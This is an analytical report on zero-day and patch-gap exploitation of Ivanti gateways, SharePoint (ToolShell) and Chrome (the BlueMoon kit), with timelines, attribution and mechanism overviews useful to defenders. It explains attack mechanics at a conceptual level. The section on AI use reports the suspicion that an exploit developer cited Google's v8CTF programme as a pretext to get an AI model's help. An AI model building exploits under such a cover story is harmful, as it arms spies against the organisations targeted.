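Nobody has published a count of how many of the 1,700 web shells the attackers later used. There is also no known study of individual Ivanti web shells like the one Tyler Hudak did in the Exchange case.

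The web shells may not have been useful for long. Volexity wrote that there was "likely a period" in which UTA0178 could have used its access before owners applied the workaround. Volexity's scan could not detect the web shell on gateways with the workaround, so the workaround may have cut the attackers off from it too. In that case, on many gateways they had only a few days to steal passwords or install something more durable.

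Stolen passwords would have stayed useful for longer. On 22 January Censys found a credential-stealing backdoor on 412 gateways, about 1.6 per cent of those online. If all 412 were among the 1,700 hacked gateways Volexity had counted, the attackers had installed the backdoor on roughly a quarter of them. That overlap is uncertain because some owners had cleaned up their gateways by then and several groups were using similar password-stealing code.

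In an update from February, *Watchtower provides more details on Ivanti 0-days, increased exploitation to be expected*, from the French security provider Orange Cyberdefense, judged that attackers still controlled an unknown number of gateways, some since the mass attack in mid-January. The company could date some of the intrusions precisely from files the attackers had left behind.

The mass attack therefore gave the group many networks, and it could decide later which were worth its time. Whether the group gained much intelligence from them is unknown. Its theft from MITRE after the disclosure is well documented, but the group had broken in there before the mass attack, so the theft did not depend on it.

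### Checks, resets and the order to disconnect

Owners first had to find out whether attackers had hacked their gateway. They were supposed to do this with Ivanti's integrity checker, which looks for altered files. One version was built into the gateway, and customers could download an external one. According to TechTarget, Ivanti advised customers to run the external version after it saw attackers trying to tamper with the built-in one. In mid-January the company was "confident" that both would work.

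At the end of February, CISA and partner agencies in several countries warned that attackers could deceive both versions of Ivanti's integrity checker. An intruder could remove traces of the attack before a check, and the checker did not examine every part of the gateway. The agencies had also found in their own laboratory that an intruder might keep full control of a gateway even after a factory reset. Ivanti replied that it knew of no real attack in which this had succeeded.

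Attackers did try to keep their access through software upgrades and factory resets, using malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in a report from the same week. Unlike UNC4841's malware on a few Barracuda appliances, it failed, because it did not account for a change of encryption key on the gateway. Mandiant attributed the Ivanti malware to UNC5325, another suspected Chinese group, so it is not evidence of what UNC5221 did to keep its access.

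The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) reported that attackers had also begun to bypass the workaround and install several new web shells, including the BUSHWALK shell seen at MITRE. They got past the login again with CVE-2024-21893, a server-side request forgery flaw like the first Exchange one. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable Ivanti Connect Secure Special Report* (2024) explained that they could then use the old command injection flaw, which the workaround had never removed.

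CISA's orders became stricter as these problems emerged. Its emergency directive of 19 January gave federal civilian agencies until 22 January to apply the workaround. Agencies also had to check their gateways and remove any hacked ones, but could keep using the rest. On 31 January CISA ordered agencies to disconnect every Connect Secure and Policy Secure gateway by the end of 2 February, whether or not they had found signs of a break-in.

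Before reconnecting a gateway, an agency had to reset it, install a patched version, and replace the certificates, keys and passwords stored on it. It also had to treat user accounts linked to the gateway as stolen. CISA required more than patching because it could no longer rely on the workaround to keep attackers out or on the integrity checker to find those already inside.

The same day, Ivanti disclosed CVE-2024-21893 and released its first patches. On 2 February, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gave similar advice in *Active Exploitation of Zero Day Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024), telling all users to isolate affected gateways as far as possible. At the end of the month, CISA and its partners urged organisations to consider whether to keep using the gateways at all, according to Unit 42.

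### Ivanti's zero-days in 2025 and 2026

Attackers exploited another unknown flaw in Connect Secure, CVE-2025-0282, the following winter. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) traces the attacks back to mid-December 2024. Ivanti disclosed the flaw on 8 January 2025, almost exactly a year after the earlier disclosure. This time the integrity checker helped reveal the attacks.

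The attackers may have been the same. Mandiant linked some of the activity to a cluster it called UNC5337, which it judged with moderate confidence to be part of UNC5221, according to Deepwatch's *Cyber Intel Brief* (2025). But Mandiant also thought several groups might have been involved. There is no known report that the original group responded to disclosure with another mass attack, so the 2025 case repeats the quiet phase of 2024, but it is unclear whether it repeats the surge.

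In January 2026 the number of victims did rise sharply, but from attacks on a different Ivanti product, Endpoint Manager Mobile, which companies use to manage employees' phones. When Ivanti disclosed two flaws in the product on 29 January, the company knew of attacks on a "very limited number" of customers, Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber Security Week in Review* (2026) reported. Germany's federal cybersecurity office later warned of widespread exploitation, according to Telekom Security's *Mass exploitation of CVE-2026-1281 and CVE-2026-1340 in Ivanti EPMM* (2026).

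The sequence looks like that of 2024, but many new attackers could have produced it even if the first attackers had changed nothing, as probably happened with NetScaler. To show that the original group was responsible, investigators would need something like the GIFTEDVISITOR evidence, which connected the mass attack with the earlier targeted ones.

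## Microsoft SharePoint, 2025: attacks around an incomplete patch

Organisations use Microsoft SharePoint to store and share documents, and many run it on their own servers. In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 of these servers. Microsoft had released patches on 8 July, ten days before the mass attacks began, but skilled attackers could get around them. The company issued emergency updates on 20 and 21 July.

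Early reports described the mass attacks as zero-day attacks that defeated the July patches. Eye Security, the European company that first reported the attacks, later withdrew that description and concluded that the attackers had probably used the original flaws on unpatched servers. Suspected state hackers were trying the exploit by 7 July, before any patch existed, but the public evidence does not show that they carried out the mass attacks.

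### How ToolShell works

Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at Viettel Cyber Security, demonstrated the exploit on 16 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative. He won $100,000, according to Briefly's *Blame a leak for Microsoft SharePoint attacks*. Contestants explain their method to the vendor in a private room afterwards, not on stage.

Khoa named the exploit ToolShell, after ToolPane.aspx, the SharePoint page it attacks. It combines two flaws:

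1. The attacker sends a request to ToolPane.aspx. One of its headers, the Referer, falsely claims that the visitor has come from SharePoint's sign-out page. SharePoint then lets the request through without a login (CVE-2025-49706).
2. The request carries data that SharePoint converts back into program objects, a step called deserialization. SharePoint does not properly check what these objects will do, so the attacker can use them to run commands on the server (CVE-2025-49704).

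A single request is enough, Khoa wrote in a post reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770*.

Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) describes how the company came across the attacks. On 18 July its monitoring software flagged a customer's server. The analysts first suspected a stolen password, but the log showed no username, and the visitor had supposedly just signed out.

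### Why stolen machine keys work after a patch

The attackers had saved a web shell called spinstall0.aspx on the server. It only displayed the server's machine keys to anyone who opened its address, whereas most web shells run commands.

SharePoint uses these keys to sign view state, a block of data that a web page sends to the browser and the browser returns with its next request. The server checks the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the data. An attacker who has the keys can write view state that contains a command, sign it and attach it to an ordinary request. SharePoint accepts the signature, deserializes the data and runs the command. The attacker no longer needs ToolShell, so patching it does not stop this attack.

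Unlike the session tokens stolen with Citrix Bleed, machine keys remain valid until an administrator replaces them. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) therefore told customers to replace the keys after updating and to restart the web server. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) advised replacing them both before and after the update. The first replacement shuts out anyone who has the old keys, and the second shuts out anyone who steals the new ones before the update.

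Even then, some intruders could remain. CISA warned that malicious modules added to the server's configuration would load again at the restart unless someone removed them by hand. The absence of spinstall0.aspx did not prove that a server was clean either, because ToolShell can run entirely in memory.

The spinstall0.aspx file had no password, unlike the China Chopper shells on Exchange servers, so anyone who guessed its address could read the keys. Eye Security found hacked servers this way. Other attackers could have collected keys the same way from servers they had never broken into.

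### From the contest to the emergency updates

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Khoa demonstrates the exploit |
| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft tells its security partners about the flaws |
| 7 July | First known attempts to exploit them |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases the first patches |
| 10 July | Khoa names ToolShell and hints at the page it attacks |
| About 15 July | The security company Code White shows that it has reproduced the exploit |
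| 17 July | A researcher known as irsdl posts about the sign-out header; Eye Security later dates a small first wave, probably a test, to this day |
| 18 July | First widely successful wave, from 18:06 UTC |
| 19 July | Second wave; Microsoft confirms attacks |
| 20–21 July | Microsoft releases emergency updates |
| From 21 July | Several further waves |

The attempts on 7 July were zero-day attacks. Check Point, another security company, saw one against a major Western government, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors*. The number of victims rose sharply only on 18 July, ten days after Microsoft released the first patches.

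### Did the mass attacks get around the first patches?

In its first notice, Microsoft said attackers were exploiting "a variant" of the login flaw and no patch was available, according to a copy in GCVE's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025). CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerability (CVE-2025-53770)* (2025) repeated this. Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025) also described a new zero-day.

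On 22 July CISA corrected its alert to say that the attackers were exploiting the two original flaws. It said the two new ones, CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771, could bypass the July patches but were not being actively exploited. Eye Security made the same correction a week later. It had assumed that the emergency updates responded to the attacks it had seen, but now thought that servers with the July patches should have been immune to those attacks.

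The correction is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Eye Security made the correction because of comments by irsdl and a clarification from Microsoft, and published no new forensic findings. Microsoft had an interest in showing that its July patches had protected the customers who installed them, and its customer guidance still described spinstall0.aspx as a sign of an attack through CVE-2025-53770. A server hacked on 18 July despite having the July patches would disprove the correction, but Eye Security does not describe one.

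### How many servers did the attackers hack?

The figure of more than 400 comes from Eye Security's scan of over 23,000 SharePoint servers. The company requested spinstall0.aspx from each server and looked for a short reply in the format of the machine keys. It had to check the content of each reply because SharePoint reports success even when a file does not exist. By this measure, about 1.7 per cent of the servers had been hacked.

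The true number was probably higher. The scan could not find attacks that ran only in memory, and it would have missed web shells with names it did not look for. It would also have missed compromised servers whose owners had deleted the file or disconnected the server.

An earlier figure of about 100 victims, in TechNadu's *SharePoint Exploits Impact 100 Entities*, also came from Eye Security, which had scanned just over 8,000 servers by then. The rise from 100 to 400 therefore reflects a wider search as well as new break-ins. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) later gave the count as more than 400 "government agencies and corporations", but Eye Security had counted systems, not organisations. The article listed the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons,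 among the victims.

### Which attacks came from a state?

In Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), published on 22 July, the company named three groups that were using the exploit.

| Group | Link to China, according to Microsoft | Usual activity |
|---|---|---|
| Linen Typhoon | State actor | Stealing intellectual property from government, defence and human rights organisations |
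| Violet Typhoon | State actor | Spying on former officials, think tanks, universities and media |
| Storm-2603 | Based in China, with moderate confidence | Ransomware; Microsoft could not determine its aims |

The Hacker News' *Ongoing SharePoint Exploits* (2025) lists Lucky Mouse as another name for Linen Typhoon. ESET saw Lucky Mouse use the Exchange exploit on 1 March 2021, a day before Microsoft's patch. If the two names refer to the same hackers, the group has twice had an exploit for a Microsoft server product at about the time of the patch.

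Microsoft found no links between Storm-2603 and other known Chinese groups. From 18 July, Storm-2603 used ToolShell to install the Warlock ransomware. After breaking into a server, it switched off Microsoft's antivirus, stole passwords from memory and moved to other machines. It then spread the ransomware by changing Group Policy, the settings that a Windows network distributes to its computers. This looks like ordinary crime, but Microsoft did not rule out another purpose.

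Microsoft does not make clear who was active before the patch. Its analysis "suggests" that attempts began as early as 7 July, and it says the actors "include" all three groups. It does not say which group made the first attempts or whether any succeeded before 8 July. Microsoft bases the attribution on methods that matched the groups' earlier behaviour, which it describes only in general terms.

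The mass attacks are even harder to attribute. Microsoft lists the internet address behind the second wave, on 19 July, but does not assign it to a group, and it does not list the address behind the wave of 18 July. Storm-2603 may have been responsible for some of the victims, since it used spinstall0.aspx and began deploying ransomware on 18 July. But Microsoft saw that file in attacks by several groups.

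Other investigators give conflicting descriptions of the early attacks. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant told CyberScoop that the early zero-day exploitation was "broad and opportunistic" and that at least one of those responsible had links to China. *SharePoint under fire* (Paganini, 2025) reports that SentinelOne saw three clusters of attacks from 17 July, did not attribute them, and thought the first targets were valuable organisations. The two companies have different customers, so both may be accurate about what they saw.

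Microsoft's findings are good evidence that Chinese state groups used ToolShell around the time of the patch. They do not show that those groups hacked more organisations because the patch was coming, or that they were responsible for the waves of attacks Eye Security counted.

### Did the details leak from Microsoft's partners?

On 25 July Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from MAPP, the partner programme that had also come under suspicion after the Exchange attacks. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

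Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere", as quoted by Briefly. He said Microsoft had told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, in remarks reported by BornCity. The attacks therefore began on the day of the last notice, thirteen days after the first.

Childs was well placed to know the dates, but his own organisation had run the contest, so the details could also have leaked from there. He also argued that the exploit seen on 7 July could bypass the patch released a day later, which would suggest that the attackers had seen the patch in advance. That argument is much weaker if the attackers were using the original flaws, as CISA and Eye Security later said.

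The timing alone cannot show whether the source was a MAPP member, someone at Microsoft or a thief who had hacked one of the people involved. Investigators have published no clue comparable to the "orange" password in the Exchange attacks.

The contest could explain the attacks without a leak. It was public knowledge from 16 May that an attacker could take over SharePoint by combining a login bypass with a deserialization flaw. A capable group then had more than seven weeks to look for the same flaws. Khoa wrote on 10 July that the Zero Day Initiative had already named the ToolPane page, but did not say when. If this happened well before 7 July, the search would have been much easier.

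A group that found the flaws in this way, or already knew of them, would also have had a reason to act in early July. Microsoft had received the details at the contest and normally releases patches once a month, so any monthly release could have ended the exploit's secrecy. But 7 July is only the date of the earliest reported attempt. If attacks began weeks earlier and went undetected, they only appear to have started close to the patch.

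Analysis of the patch can explain the waves of attacks around 17 July, but not the attacks on 7 July. Code White reproduced the exploit about a week after the patch. Posts by Khoa and irsdl gave further clues, and the attackers' requests on 18 July carried the same sign-out header that irsdl had written about the day before. The attackers may have copied it from him, or they may already have had it, since the probable test on 17 July took place on the same day as his post, and Eye Security does not give the hour of the post.

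### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft restricted MAPP in July 2025, and the change became public on 20 August. Members in countries such as China, which require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Microsoft now sends them a general written description when it releases the patch. According to Claims Journal, these members had previously received information at least 24 hours before the public, and at least a dozen of them were Chinese.

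A 2021 Chinese law requires anyone who identifies a vulnerability to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The law does not obviously cover a flaw that a company hears about from Microsoft. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, argued for the restriction on broader grounds, saying that Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives whatever the exact rule.

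The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, went further, writing that the change "appears to confirm" that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers (FDD, 2025). But Microsoft could sensibly have closed a possible route without knowing that anyone had used it. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, thought public attention to Chinese hacking had probably put pressure on the company.

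Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy would not discuss the inquiry's findings and said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". As of October 2026, Microsoft is not known to have published a conclusion.

The restriction would not stop leaks caused by theft from Microsoft itself, a researcher or a partner in another country. It also leaves the affected companies' customers without ready protection on the day Microsoft releases the patch, when other attackers begin to study it.

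### What an incomplete patch does to the window

Any patch helps attackers find the flaw it is meant to fix. If the patch is incomplete, customers who install it are still open to a slightly different attack, and they have little reason to suspect it.

For SharePoint, the protection depended on which steps an owner had taken:

| State of the server | Original exploit | Ways around the July patches | Machine keys stolen earlier |
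|---|---|---|---|
| No July patches | Works | Work | Work |
| July patches only | Blocked | Work | Work |
| Emergency update | Blocked | Blocked | Work |
| Emergency update and new keys | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

An owner who patched on 8 July therefore remained vulnerable for about twelve days, or thirteen with SharePoint 2016, which received its update last. If CISA's correction is right, attackers did not exploit the remaining weakness before the emergency updates arrived. Most victims of the mass attacks had not patched at all.

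The confusion about the patches may also have done harm. On 19 and 20 July, server owners who had not installed the July patches could read that no patch existed for the flaw under attack, although the July patches would probably have stopped the exploit then in use. Microsoft did advise customers to turn on a feature that lets antivirus software inspect incoming requests or, if they could not, to disconnect the server.

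Attackers exploited new SharePoint flaws in 2026 and again stole machine keys to keep their access, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Urges Administrators to Patch Actively Exploited SharePoint Server Vulnerabilities*. ThaiCERT also passed on a warning about CVE-2026-55040, which Microsoft had already patched and which had no known exploitation at the time. By 28 August, CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026) listed that flaw as actively exploited too.

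## Chrome, 2026: four spy groups with one exploit kit

Google builds its Chrome browser on Chromium, an open-source project whose code anyone can read. In August 2026, Chromium's developers published the fix for a serious flaw almost four weeks before Chrome users received it, and spies attacked users in the meantime. *Once in a BlueMoon*, by the email security company Proofpoint, describes four groups that used the same exploit kit, a ready-made package of exploits, within a week of each other. Proofpoint named the kit BlueMoon.

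After the Exchange and SharePoint attacks, investigators asked whether someone had leaked a private report. The BlueMoon attackers did not need a leak, because the public code showed them where the flaw was and that an update was coming.

### A fix that attackers could read first

The Chromium project received a report of the flaw, CVE-2026-85046, on 4 August, according to ilSoftware.it's *BlueMoon*. Developers added the fix to the public code on 7 August. Google released it in stable Chrome, the version most people use, on 3 September, after a patch gap of 27 days.

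Google tries to limit what outsiders can learn during this time. In its notes for Chrome 152, Google says it may restrict access to bug reports until most users have the fix. But the changed code remains public.

The attacker first has to find a useful change among many. The first stable version of Chrome 152 alone contained 327 security fixes. WA SOC's *Chromium V8 Type Confusion* (2026), a Western Australian government advisory, lists a later version of Chrome 152 as the first one safe from CVE-2026-85046, so the fix for that vulnerability was not among the 327.

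Proofpoint thinks the kit's developer probably worked from the public fixes. The first known attack came on 28 August, three weeks after the fix appeared in the code and six days before the fix reached users. The developer could also have found the flaw independently or seen the private report, but no published evidence supports either explanation.

Volexity observed that the flaw was still a zero-day for users of stable Chrome, even though it was already an n-day for anyone reading Chromium's code. IntelFusions' *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (2026) misleadingly describes the groups as exploiting "freshly patched bugs", since the attacks began before users could install any of the patches.

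### Three flaws in a row

BlueMoon combined two flaws in Chrome with one in Windows:

1. The victim clicked a link in an email and opened a web page that exploited CVE-2026-85046. This flaw is in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and it let the attacker read and change part of the engine's memory.
2. V8 has its own sandbox, a barrier that should confine such damage to that part of the memory. The second flaw, CVE-2026-87491, let the attacker get past it and run code inside the process that displays the web page.
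3. Chrome gives that process very few rights on the computer. The attacker used the Windows flaw, CVE-2026-85880, to gain the rights needed to act outside the browser. The kit then downloaded and started a program of the attacker's choice.

The third step worked only on older versions of Windows, including several releases of Windows 10, two server versions and the first release of Windows 11. On a newer system, the attack would have got no further than the browser.

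Google fixed the second Chrome flaw on 8 September, and Microsoft fixed the Windows flaw the same day. Users who had installed the Chrome update of 3 September were already safe from the kit, because the kit could no longer complete its first step.

### Which groups used BlueMoon

Volexity independently detected the exploits on 1 September while monitoring phishing emails to non-governmental organisations (NGOs). CyberInsider reports that the group involved, which Volexity calls UTA0560, used effectively the same exploit code as the group Proofpoint had seen first, but different malware. A later Volexity report, *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Cash and Lancaster, 2026), adds another group, UTA0565.

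| First seen | Group | Seen by | Targets | Link to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | TA412, also called APT31 or Violet Typhoon | Proofpoint | US NGOs, mining companies and commodity traders | State-sponsored |
| 1 September | UTA0560 | Volexity | NGOs | China-linked |
| 2 September | UNK_LateNight | Proofpoint | US aerospace companies | China-aligned |
| 2 September | UNK_DoubleCheck | Proofpoint | A manufacturer in Vietnam | Not attributed |
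| 3 September | UNK_QuietRacket | Proofpoint | Government, consulting and financial organisations in Indonesia and Singapore | Suspected |
| 3 September | UTA0565 | Volexity | Asian government bodies | Chinese, according to Volexity |

The two companies name groups separately, so some of the six names could refer to the same hackers. More groups may also have used the kit. *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) reports that Proofpoint suspected two groups besides its four, though these two may be the ones Volexity saw.

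The link to China is best documented for TA412. In 2024 US prosecutors charged seven Chinese nationals over its activities, alleging that the group worked through a Wuhan company created by the Hubei branch of the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft, which calls the group Violet Typhoon, had also named it among those using the SharePoint exploit in 2025.

Proofpoint uses the prefix "UNK_" for clusters it has not watched long enough to name permanently. UNK_LateNight installed ShadowPad, the backdoor that several Chinese groups were already sharing before the Exchange attacks. The use of ShadowPad is evidence of a link to China, but so many groups have it that it is little help in identifying which one was responsible.

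Proofpoint is confident that UNK_DoubleCheck was spying but has not attributed it to any country. Mark Kelly, a researcher at the company, told Martin, "We're not saying they are not China-aligned." The summary above Martin's article nevertheless refers to "at least four China-linked" groups. Proofpoint has linked three to China, one of them only as a suspicion.

### Did the attacks speed up because of the patch?

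CyberScoop's *Chinese espionage groups swarm to exploit triple-link chain of zero-days* quotes Kelly as saying that the activity peaked on 2 and 3 September, "immediately prior to the Chrome patch being released". It then continued intermittently until at least 8 September. The number of groups and attempted attacks rose, but no one has published a count of the computers these groups hacked.

The groups had good reason to expect a patch. Anyone who knew that the fix was in Chromium's code could guess that it would reach Chrome within weeks, although the exact day was harder to predict. In the Exchange case, by contrast, a group would have needed inside information to know that Microsoft had nearly finished its patch.

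But the attacks may also have sped up the patch. Proofpoint alerted the vendors when it saw the exploits, and its published rule for detecting BlueMoon is dated 1 September, so Google may have known about the attacks before they peaked. Google released the second Chrome fix in Chrome 153, five days after the first, and might have held both fixes for that version if nobody had been exploiting the flaws.

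A simpler explanation for the peak is that several groups received the kit at the start of September and used it at once. The dates alone can't show whether they would have waited given more time. Proofpoint's case that they were in a hurry depends more on how they carried out the attacks.

### Signs of haste

In every case Proofpoint saw, the attackers set up the exploit's delivery websites and servers on the day of the campaign or in the days just before it. This is consistent with a rush but is fairly weak evidence by itself. Phishers often use new web addresses because security filters have not blocked them yet.

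Once the kit had broken out of the browser, its default way of installing malware was to open a command window and use curl, an ordinary download tool, to save a program in a temporary folder. Browsers rarely do this, so security software had several chances to notice. Kelly thought the sloppiness probably came from the race against the patch. A working set of exploits for Chrome is rare and valuable, so an owner who hoped to keep using it would normally take more care.

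The Windows component also suggests that the developer was short of time. Its compilation date was in 2025, and Proofpoint did not think the date was forged, so the developer seems to have added an existing exploit to the new Chrome ones. As a result, the kit failed on any computer with a newer version of Windows. With several more months, the developer might have found an exploit that also worked on newer versions, though this may have been the only Windows exploit available.

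Some groups were more careful than others. UNK_DoubleCheck disguised the kit's code, and UNK_QuietRacket rewrote the final step to install different files. Cash and Lancaster found that UTA0565 had replaced the curl command with a download inside the browser. The group also removed the label that Windows puts on files from the internet, which can trigger a warning when someone opens them. These groups made the kit harder to detect even though they had it for at most a few days before Google released the patch.

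### Hurried, but still choosing targets

TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware* says the groups used BlueMoon "loudly". The word fits how the kit installed malware, but not how the groups chose their victims.

TA412 wrote to a small number of organisations, sometimes posing as students looking for internships. In some cases it exchanged several messages with a person before sending the link. UNK_LateNight sent aerospace companies fake requests for quotations, with links to websites that imitated those of real firms in the industry. UNK_QuietRacket used the names of real conferences in Indonesia. Its pages tried the exploit, then redirected the visitor to the real conference website. TA412 used the same trick.

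Proofpoint had directly observed fewer than 20 targeted organisations when it published its findings on 9 September. Kelly believed the true number was much higher. The company filters email, so it would probably have noticed if the groups had emailed the link to thousands of organisations. It could more easily have missed attacks through hacked websites or chat messages.

UTA0565 may have had more varied targets, though it still chose its emails' themes for particular readers. One email supported Chow Hang-tung, an activist imprisoned in Hong Kong. In others, the group pretended to be the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, or the news site China Digital Times. Kapko (2026), in *Volexity spots another China-aligned threat group exploiting Chrome and Microsoft defects*, adds that Volexity found web addresses probably used in similar campaigns against media organisations, halal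 restaurant search sites and corporate training organisations.

The contrast with Ivanti is partly technical, since a browser exploit works only if somebody opens the malicious page. The groups could still have tried to reach many more people, for example by sending the link in bulk or placing the exploit on a popular website, but nothing published so far shows that they did.

The approaching patch seems to have made the groups less careful about avoiding detection, but they still used the exploit on the sort of organisation that spies would want to hack anyway, rather than on everyone they could reach.

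### Did the developer use AI?

Proofpoint found several features in BlueMoon's code that are common in programs written with AI tools:

- Long comments explained earlier failures, how the developer had corrected them, and what later changes must not break.
- The program recorded its own progress in great detail and asked whoever was testing it to "please send the full log back".
- One comment referred to a "handover" document with the full history of the work. AI coding tools often use such documents to carry information from one session to the next.

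The code also mentioned v8CTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for exploits against V8. The developer may have been working on an entry, or, according to Proofpoint, may have used the programme as a pretext so that an AI model would treat the exploit as legitimate research and agree to help.

Elastic Security Labs' *PHANTOMPULSE*, a study of unrelated malware, treats similar signs, including numbered steps and unusually wordy status messages, as strong indications of AI assistance. But people also write detailed logs, especially when the developer and the tester work in different places, and a human team would have reason to write a handover document. Proofpoint says no single feature "conclusively confirms" that the developer used AI, and even several together would not show how much of the work the AI did.

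The speed of the work doesn't settle the question either. If the developer started from the fix of 7 August, the kit was ready within three weeks. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes how security researchers used AI tools in 2026 to build a set of Chrome exploits from five flaws over three months of part-time work. But those researchers had to find flaws themselves. BlueMoon's developer could read the fixes for both Chrome flaws and already had an exploit for Windows, so three weeks might have been enough for a skilled person without AI.

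Whether or not AI helped in this case, Kelly thinks it has made the patch gap more dangerous. He told Martin that attackers had rarely turned a public fix into a working exploit within four weeks, so the delay used to be "pretty reasonable". He had since seen people on social media use AI to build exploits from Chromium's fixes. Google Threat Intelligence Group had also predicted that attackers would use AI to speed up exploit development in 2026. If attackers routinely use AI this way, they will have working exploits sooner after a fix becomes public. AI that finds new bugs could also reduce the value of the exploits states keep in reserve.

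### How did the groups get the same kit?

The groups did not develop BlueMoon independently. Kelly said the code was "practically identical", down to the variable names and comments. Cash and Lancaster found that two of the main components in UTA0565's version were identical to those in the versions Volexity had analysed earlier. But the groups added their own malware, servers and disguises, which is why Proofpoint thinks they were separate organisations rather than one group with several names.

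Proofpoint suggests that the groups may have had a common supplier, either a company that sells to several of them or a "digital quartermaster" that equips them. A central organisation linked to the state could also have handed out the kit directly. Volexity goes a little further, saying that the kit's spread "suggests a coordinated effort" among Chinese hackers.

The kit's design is consistent with it having come from a supplier, because each user could enter the address of their own malware and leave the rest unchanged. The request to send back the log also suggests that the developer and the tester were different people, although the tester was not necessarily a customer.

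But Chinese groups also share malware and access with each other without any known central supplier. The Hacker News' *China-Linked UAT-8302 Targets Governments Using Shared APT Malware Across Regions* (2026) describes one group using malware that researchers had previously linked to several others. It also cites the security company Trend Micro's finding that one Chinese group had been giving another access to networks it had already hacked. TA412 could have shared BlueMoon in a similar way, which would fit its early start. But it may just have been the supplier's first customer, or the first that Proofpoint noticed.

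Groups that use the same exploit do not necessarily work for the same country. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, reported that a suspected Russian state group had used the same exploits as the spyware companies Intellexa and NSO. Those attacks came after the patches, so the Russian group had more time to buy or copy the exploits. BlueMoon's users had only days, but its code was on live web pages from 28 August, and a skilled group that found one of these pages could in principle have copied the code. This matters most for UNK_DoubleCheck, because sharing the kit with Chinese groups does not prove that it is Chinese.

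Proofpoint expected criminals to adopt BlueMoon as well, but the new user in Volexity's second report, published on 21 September, was another group of spies.

### Chrome's shorter release cycle

On 8 September, Google began releasing a new version of Chrome every two weeks, partly to deliver security fixes sooner, according to Martin. Proofpoint published its report on BlueMoon the next day. Google had probably planned the change before the attacks, since a new schedule affects everyone who develops and tests the browser.

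A two-week wait after 7 August would have ended on 21 August, a week before TA412's first known attack. But the new schedule does not guarantee that every fix will reach users within two weeks, because developers still have to test each fix and it may miss the next release. Even within two weeks, an attacker who can build an exploit in a few days would have time to use it before the update.

Not everyone receives the fix as soon as it is released. Google wrote in its notes for Chrome 152 that the update will reach users over "the coming days/weeks". The makers of Edge, Brave and Vivaldi, which also use Chromium, have to release their own updates. Meanwhile, attackers can study the finished patch as well as the public code.

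## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven episodes, with separate rows for the two involving NetScaler. Quiet use is the time from the earliest known attack to the start of the rise, so each figure is a minimum.

| Episode | Quiet use | Likely trigger | Who surged | When | What rose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | 54 days | Unknown, perhaps a leaked report | Unclear; at least five groups had the exploit before the fix | From 4 days before disclosure and the fix | Scanning, then victims | Strong for the rise, weak for Hafnium's part in it |
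| Barracuda, 2023 | 223 days | The vendor's clean-up | UNC4841, the original group | 1 or 2 days after the fix, just before disclosure | Effort to keep access | Strong |
| NetScaler, 2023 | About 8 weeks | Published exploit code | Many attackers, including LockBit affiliates | About 2 weeks after disclosure and the fix | Victims | Strong for the crowd; no proof that the first attackers were a state |
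| Ivanti, 2024 | 39 days | Disclosure | Probably UTA0178, the original group, then others | 1 day after disclosure, 20 days before the first fix | Victims | Fairly strong |
| SharePoint, 2025 | 11 days | The first patch and public clues | Unidentified attackers, perhaps including Storm-2603 | 10 days after disclosure and the first fix | Victims | Strong for the rise, weak for who caused it |
| Chrome, 2026 | 5 days | The fix in public code, or the arrival of a shared kit | At least four spy groups | 1 day before the fix reached users | Groups and attempted attacks | Moderate |
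| NetScaler, 2026 | 24 days | Published exploit code | Many unidentified attackers | Within 2 days of disclosure and the fix | Attempted attacks | Strong for the attempts, weak for actual break-ins |

The Ivanti attacks are the only case in which the original state group probably went from chosen targets to indiscriminate hacking, and Volexity had no more than medium confidence that the same group was behind both. Hafnium may have done the same with Exchange, but other groups had the exploit by then. UNC4841 sped up after Barracuda found it, but it was trying to stay inside appliances it had already hacked.

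In the Exchange episode, and later in the Chrome one, several spy groups had the same exploit before users could install a fix. In both NetScaler episodes, many attackers arrived after researchers published exploit code. The SharePoint episode may have combined the two patterns. Mandiant found at least two clusters of attackers using the SharePoint exploit as a zero-day and three more using it after the patches of late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If Mandiant counted any use before the late-July patches as zero-day use, some of those attackers may have hacked servers that the patches of 8 July would have protected.

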